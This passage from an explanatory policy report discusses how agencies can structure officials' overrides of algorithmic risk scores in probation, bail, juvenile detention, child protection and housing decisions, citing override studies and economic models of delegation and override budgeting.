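Australia's aged care assessors can't override the algorithm, while the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied could override their model whenever they liked. Most agencies want something in between, so that an official can act on a decisive fact the model doesn't account for, but not on a hunch or a stereotype. The law sets some minimums, such as a right to be heard, but leaves agencies a lot of choice.

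### Reasons, approvals and permitted grounds

The US federal probation service combined three common safeguards. Its tool sorts people into four risk levels, which guide how closely officers supervise them. An officer who wanted a different level had to cite one of four listed grounds, such as a sex offence or severe mental illness, or write a full justification. A supervisor had to approve the change either way.

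*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) followed 58,524 people for a year after their risk assessments. Officers overrode the assessment tool's rating for 9% of them, and 98% of those overrides raised the person's risk level. Police arrested 4.2% of the people whom the tool rated low-risk but officers moved to the highest level, compared with 4.0% of low-risk people whom officers did not reclassify and 32% of people whom the tool itself put at the highest level.

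Closer supervision may have prevented some arrests among the people officers moved up, but it can't explain the gap between 4.2% and 32%, because the people the tool rated high-risk had about as much contact with their officers. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Lowenkamp, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people in the same system and again found that overrides made the tool's predictions worse.

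A rule requiring written reasons should make officials name the fact that the model lacks. Written reasons also let an agency check later whether that kind of fact predicts anything, as the Swedish caseworkers' reasons did. In federal probation, 35% of the overrides outside the listed grounds cited drug or alcohol problems, which the tool already scores. Others cited electronic monitoring or unpaid financial penalties, which mean more work for the officer but not necessarily more risk. Officers often counted a fact twice even though they had to write down their reasons. It might help to give them a form that lists the facts already in the score and has a space for what is missing.

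Vague reasons are also useless. In Nebraska, officers chose "other" for 66% of the overrides that put young people in detention in 2013–14, according to Voices for Children, an advocacy group. They most often added that the child might run away, although the state's tool already scores the risk of missing court.

The Annie E. Casey Foundation's guide *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (2006) recommends a checklist of specific reasons for overrides, plus a line for other reasons, with someone monitoring how that line is used. "Danger to others" is too broad, but a youth's threat to harm someone if released is specific enough. The guide also suggests separate boxes for parents whom staff can't find, parents who can't come yet and parents who refuse to take the child home. If staff keep ticking the first box, the agency needs to get better at finding parents, and a better forecast won't help.

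If officials must give a reason only when they override the model, agreeing with it becomes the easy option. An agency can reduce this problem by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the official agreed.

A second approval should catch one official's bias or tiredness, but it adds little if the supervisor sees only the official's side. Under the San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *Probation Department Policy/Procedure Manual*, an officer emails a supervisor the level she wants and her justification. Suppose officers request 100 overrides, of which 50 are right, and the supervisor approves 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Then 45 right overrides and 40 wrong ones go through. The supervisor would probably catch more of the wrong ones if she read the file before the officer's argument.

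Oregon's Administrative Rules require a reason for every override but let each county decide whether a supervisor must approve it. An agency can also require approval only for overrides in one direction, as Allegheny County does for closing high-risk reports. This makes sense if one kind of mistake is much worse, but it will push officials towards the other kind.

Restricting the grounds for an override keeps officials from acting on irrelevant facts, such as a defendant's looks. However, no list can include every unusual fact that would justify an override, and officials may treat a listed ground as an instruction. Federal officers overrode the tool for 77% of people convicted of sex offences. When they overrode a low-risk rating on that ground, they chose the highest level 81% of the time. The policy recommended this as a precaution until a fuller assessment could be done. The Maryland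 Department of Juvenile Services warns staff on its form that a listed factor doesn't necessarily call for an override.

Another option is to let officials adjust the score by a few points. Santa Clara County in California allowed up to three in either direction, according to the Casey Foundation's guide. An official could then change the result for a child near the cutoff but not for one far from it, where a change needs much stronger evidence. The limit would apply even when a fact the model leaves out justified a change of ten points. The guide also notes that such adjustments tend to reduce overrides, but officials may be using just as much discretion by adjusting the score instead.

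### Caps on the number of overrides

A cap limits how often an official can override the model. It can prevent mistakes if she would otherwise override the model more often than the model is wrong. But it works well only if officials give up their worst overrides first. An official who has strong reasons for five overrides and only hunches for fifteen others may keep the ones based on hunches if they feel more urgent.

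A strict cap on overrides is also unfair to people whose cases come up after the official has used them all. If a statute gives her discretion in every case, the cap may unlawfully restrict it.

It is safer to treat a high override rate as a reason to investigate. The Minnesota Department of Corrections' draft *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy* tells agencies to look into their use of overrides if the rate exceeds 20%. They might find that the problem lies with the officials, the model or the available services. The Casey Foundation describes places where children's scores indicated home confinement, but staff detained them because no such programme existed.

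In Nebraska, the model seems to have been a large part of the problem. Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Nebraska Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (RAI) Validation Study*, counted overrides in 2,258 of 5,604 cases (40%), although a supervisor had to approve each one. Officers didn't trust the tool to identify high-risk young people, and the researchers concluded that it fell short of the usual standards for predictive accuracy. A strict cap on overrides would have made officers follow a poor tool more often. The researchers recommended rebuilding the tool and found that changing the scoring could improve its predictions.

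### Limiting an official who is both informed and biased

A cap counts every override the same whether the score was just below the cutoff or far from it. Delegation theory, a branch of economics, suggests a more precise limit. The theory is about how a principal, the person or body in charge, should restrict an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different.

*Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2019) models a firm whose manager chooses a fixed number of job applicants. The firm and the manager both see each applicant's test score. The manager also interviews the applicants, which gives her useful information but also personal likes and dislikes. The firm wants the highest average quality, but the manager also cares about whom she likes. The firm can't check what she learned in the interviews and doesn't pay her for results.

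Let $m$ be the quality that the test predicts and $u$ the manager's own valuation of the applicant. Among people with the same score, let $V_I$ be the variation in her valuations that comes from useful information, and $V_B$ the variation that comes from bias. If everything follows a normal distribution and her bias is unrelated to quality, the firm's best estimate of an applicant's quality is

$$m + \frac{V_I}{V_I+V_B}(u-m)$$

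If information and bias vary equally, the fraction is one half, so an applicant she rates ten points above the test's prediction is, on average, only five points better than predicted.

The manager would exaggerate her valuations if the firm asked for them and halved the difference, so the firm can instead fix the share of applicants she accepts at each score. In one of Frankel's examples, scores run from 0 to 100. The manager must accept nobody who scores below 25, 10% of those between 25 and 50, 25% of those between 50 and 75, and half of those above 75. She chooses whom to accept within each band, so she can use what she learned about the applicants, but she can't fill the list with low scorers she likes.

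The firm should let the manager accept more applicants with low test scores if her information improves, and tie her decisions more closely to the test if her bias grows. She should have no discretion if she has no useful information or if her personal preferences overwhelm any concern for quality.

A minimum average score works in much the same way. Suppose a housing service has ten places and requires the people it houses to have an average need score of at least 70. If a caseworker houses someone with a score of 40, the other nine must average at least 73.3. If she houses someone with a score of 65, they need to average only 70.6. A cap might count either choice as one override, but the minimum average restricts her other choices more when the departure is larger. In Frankel's simulations with 12 to 96 applicants, both methods achieved most of the possible benefit, and the minimum average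 did better.

This kind of rule suits services with a fixed number of places better than it suits bail. A defendant shouldn't go to jail because the judge has already released too many other people with high scores. Fixing the average also doesn't stop an official from always favouring one ethnic group among people with the same score.

### Saving overrides for later

An official with a limited number of overrides also has to decide when to use them. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how in *Budgeting Discretion*, using a simple model of homelessness services. In each period, two households compete for one place. The default gives it to the household in greater need, and an override gives it to the one that would benefit more. If benefit is unrelated to need, an override would help in half of the periods.

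The caseworker has $K$ overrides to use over $T$ periods. Let $V(\tau,k)$ be the best total result she can expect with $\tau$ periods and $k$ overrides left. She should override now only if the gain is at least

$$V(\tau-1,k)-V(\tau-1,k-1)$$

This is the value of keeping the override for the remaining periods.

In the simplest example, an official has one override to use over two days, with one case each day. Suppose overriding the model would bring a gain in half of the cases, and that gain averages 10. On the second day she has no reason to save the override, so she will use it for any gain. Saving it on the first day is therefore worth half of 10, or 5, and that is her threshold for using it that day. She should use it for a gain of 7 but save it if the gain is only 4.

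Waiting is more worthwhile when a few gains are much larger than the rest. If every gain is exactly 10, she should override on the first day whenever there is a gain, which is half the time. If instead 90% of gains are 2 and 10% are 82, the average is still 10 and the threshold still 5, but she should override on the first day only for a gain of 82, which occurs 5% of the time. Her expected total is then 8.85, compared with 7.5 if she uses the override on the first gain she sees. Doubling every gain also doubles the threshold, so how often she should override depends on how unequal the gains are, not on their overall size.

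The model assumes that a caseworker can see exactly how much each override would achieve. If she mistakes a gain of 2 for one of 20, she will use her overrides too early, and a cap doesn't correct that mistake.

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records of homeless households in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there had no scoring formula to override, so the researchers used a decision tree, which sorts cases with a few yes-or-no questions, to infer the usual rule for choosing between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing. They counted any departure from that rule as an override.

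Caseworkers made fewer overrides into shelter after places opened up in transitional housing. For every 4.4 extra households that had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds of such an override were 19% lower. For every 5.7 extra departures from shelters, the odds of one were 16% higher. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, and overrides were more common in October, when the federal financial year starts, than in most other months.

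The model predicts early use of overrides when gains are fairly equal, but Pokharel and colleagues caution that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. For example, households that wait over a weekend may be in worse shape by Monday. They also say that the response to open places fits any theory in which discretion depends on scarcity. The data are therefore only weak evidence that caseworkers were saving their overrides for better uses.

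### Sending uncertain cases to a person

An agency could let the model settle routine cases and refer uncertain ones to an official. She would then have more time for each case, which should reduce both tiredness and automatic agreement with the model. Guo and Spiess cite Tan and colleagues (2026), who derive the best rule for calling in a human reviewer when human effort is limited and apply it to AI-assisted peer review.

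A score can be uncertain because it is close to the cutoff or because it is based on few similar cases. One defendant's estimated risk may be close to the cutoff but based on 10,000 similar cases. Another's may be 5%, far below the cutoff, but based on only 12. The second estimate is much less reliable, and a mistake about the first defendant does less harm on average because his risk is so close to the cutoff. An agency that refers only borderline scores to its officials will therefore use much of their time on cases where they can improve decisions least.

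The model also can't flag a decisive fact that is missing from its data. When Allegheny's faulty system replaced earlier reports with zeros, nothing in the resulting low scores showed that they were wrong. An agency should therefore send officials a random sample of the cases the model classifies as routine, and let people ask for a review.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

If an official records her own view before she sees the score, the score can't influence that view. She is also less likely to treat the score as independent confirmation of a suspicion that came from the score. The agency can then see whether the score changed her mind, which it can't tell from a record of final decisions.

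However, officials may defend a view once they have committed to it, as the Douglas County teams perhaps did. Teams in the other Colorado county saw the score earlier and seem to have used it better, but the counties also differed in other ways.

As a compromise, an agency could ask the official for a quick estimate, such as a 20% chance of harm, before showing her the score, and let her discuss the case only afterwards. She may find it easier to revise a rough number than a decision she has just defended to colleagues. The agency could test this by randomly varying the order of these steps.

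### Showing facts instead of a recommendation

A tool can also help an official without recommending a decision. Guo and Spiess propose an algorithm that searches the whole file and highlights the few facts that matter most in that case. In their simulation with housing data, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home.

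In child protection, such a tool might show a caseworker one family's recent hospital visits and another family's missed school days. This could help a caseworker who has ten minutes to read a 300-page file. She can also check each fact, whereas a summary written by a language model may contain false statements.

But officials have to interpret what the tool leaves out. If it highlights hospital visits whenever there are any, a caseworker who knows this can infer that there were none when none are highlighted, while one who doesn't know it will guess. Guo and Spiess show that a tool designed for people who make such inferences can perform arbitrarily badly for people who take the facts at face value. They recommend designing for the second group, which also takes much less computation.

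The paper's main model assumes that the tool's designer and the official want the same thing. But an agency that wanted fewer investigations could design the tool to highlight only reassuring facts, all of them true. Someone outside the team that runs the tool should therefore check which facts it leaves out.

### Feedback and individual records

Officials can't learn from overrides if they never hear how the cases turned out. But hearing only about disasters can make their decisions worse, as seems to have happened with the bail judges who became harsher after a violent crime. Comparing results with the forecast is more useful. For instance, a judge might learn that 13 of the 40 defendants she released because of an employer's promise later failed. If each had a score of 34%, the model predicted about 14 failures, so the promises added almost no information to the score.

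She can't get the same feedback about people she detained. The agency could show her how similar defendants fared when other judges released them, but those judges may have noticed something reassuring about them.

An agency could give officials with good results more freedom to override the model. This is sensible in principle, because bail judges differ greatly in skill and some of the difference lasts. But most officials handle too few cases for the agency to judge their skill reliably.

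Suppose 20 equally skilled officials each make 50 lenient overrides a year, and each override has a 20% chance of ending in failure. By luck alone, the lowest failure rate among the officials will be about 10% and the highest about 30%. A manager who rewards the official with the lowest rate and restricts the one with the highest is responding only to chance.

Even if skill varies, a single year's result needs a large correction. With 50 cases and a true rate near 20%, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 5.7 percentage points. If officials' true failure rates typically differ from the average by 3 points, the share of an official's apparent advantage that is likely to be real is

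$$\frac{3^2}{3^2+5.7^2}\approx 0.22$$

An official with a recorded failure rate of 10% therefore probably has a true rate closer to 18%. If she had 1,000 cases, the fraction would be about 0.85, and her record would be a much better guide to her true rate.

In the federal probation study, for example, officers moved only 20 people from moderate to low/moderate risk, and police arrested two of them within a year. That 10% rate matches the lower risk level, but it is only weak evidence that the officers judged well. If those 20 people had been as risky as everyone else at the moderate level, there would still have been about an 18% chance that police would arrest two or fewer of them.

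You can't tell much about an official's skill from how much freedom she uses. In Frankel's model, a firm that doesn't know how good its managers are can set the same minimum average score for all of them. Managers with a lot of useful information will go down to the minimum, but so will managers with strong biases.

Agencies can often learn more if they group overrides by reason instead of by official. If 60 judges each release 20 people a year because of an employer's promise, the agency has 1,200 cases a year to test whether such promises help. If they do, it could give every judge more freedom to use that reason.

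### Monitoring overrides

An agency can evaluate overrides only if it logs each official's view before seeing the score, the score itself, the final decision and the reason for any override. It should also log the override requests that supervisors refuse, because otherwise it can't tell whether supervisors are blocking good overrides or bad ones. Maryland's form asks staff what they would have decided in cases where detention is mandatory. Their answers could show where a rule conflicts with officials' judgement, although people may choose differently when their answer won't affect the case.

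The agency should compare officials with the model at the same rate of harsh decisions, using randomly assigned cases if it can. It should examine harsh and lenient overrides separately, because good results from one kind can hide bad results from the other. It should also check whether officials override more often for one group than another among people with the same score, and whether those overrides turn out equally well across groups.

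Some cases should go to officials without a score, so that the agency can compare decisions made with and without the tool. One county in the western United States got this comparison by accident, because its software could show a child protection score only in morning meetings. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this accident to study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Teams that could see the score investigated fewer low-risk reports, but the effect was modest and weakened over time. An agency that stopped monitoring after a few months would have overestimated the tool's effect. Minnesota's draft policy requires agencies to retest their tools at least every five years, which seems infrequent when a tool's effect can change within months.

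If officials keep overriding a model for the same reason, the model may be missing a useful fact. *Betting Against the Odds*, a study of 15,744 people convicted of crimes in Quebec, found that overrides were rare and concentrated in a few combinations of characteristics. Such a pattern could come from a gap in the model or from a prejudice the officials share, so the agency has to test the reason before it changes anything.

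To test whether employers' promises predict attendance, a court would need to record them for every defendant, including those whose judges followed the model. If judges record promises only when they override, the court won't know which of the other defendants had one. Suppose that, among released defendants with a score of 34%, 22% of those with a promise miss court, compared with 36% of the others. If that difference also appears in new cases and isn't just a result of whom judges chose to release, the court should add promises to the model. It should then tell judges that the score now includes promises, so that judges don't count the same promise twice.
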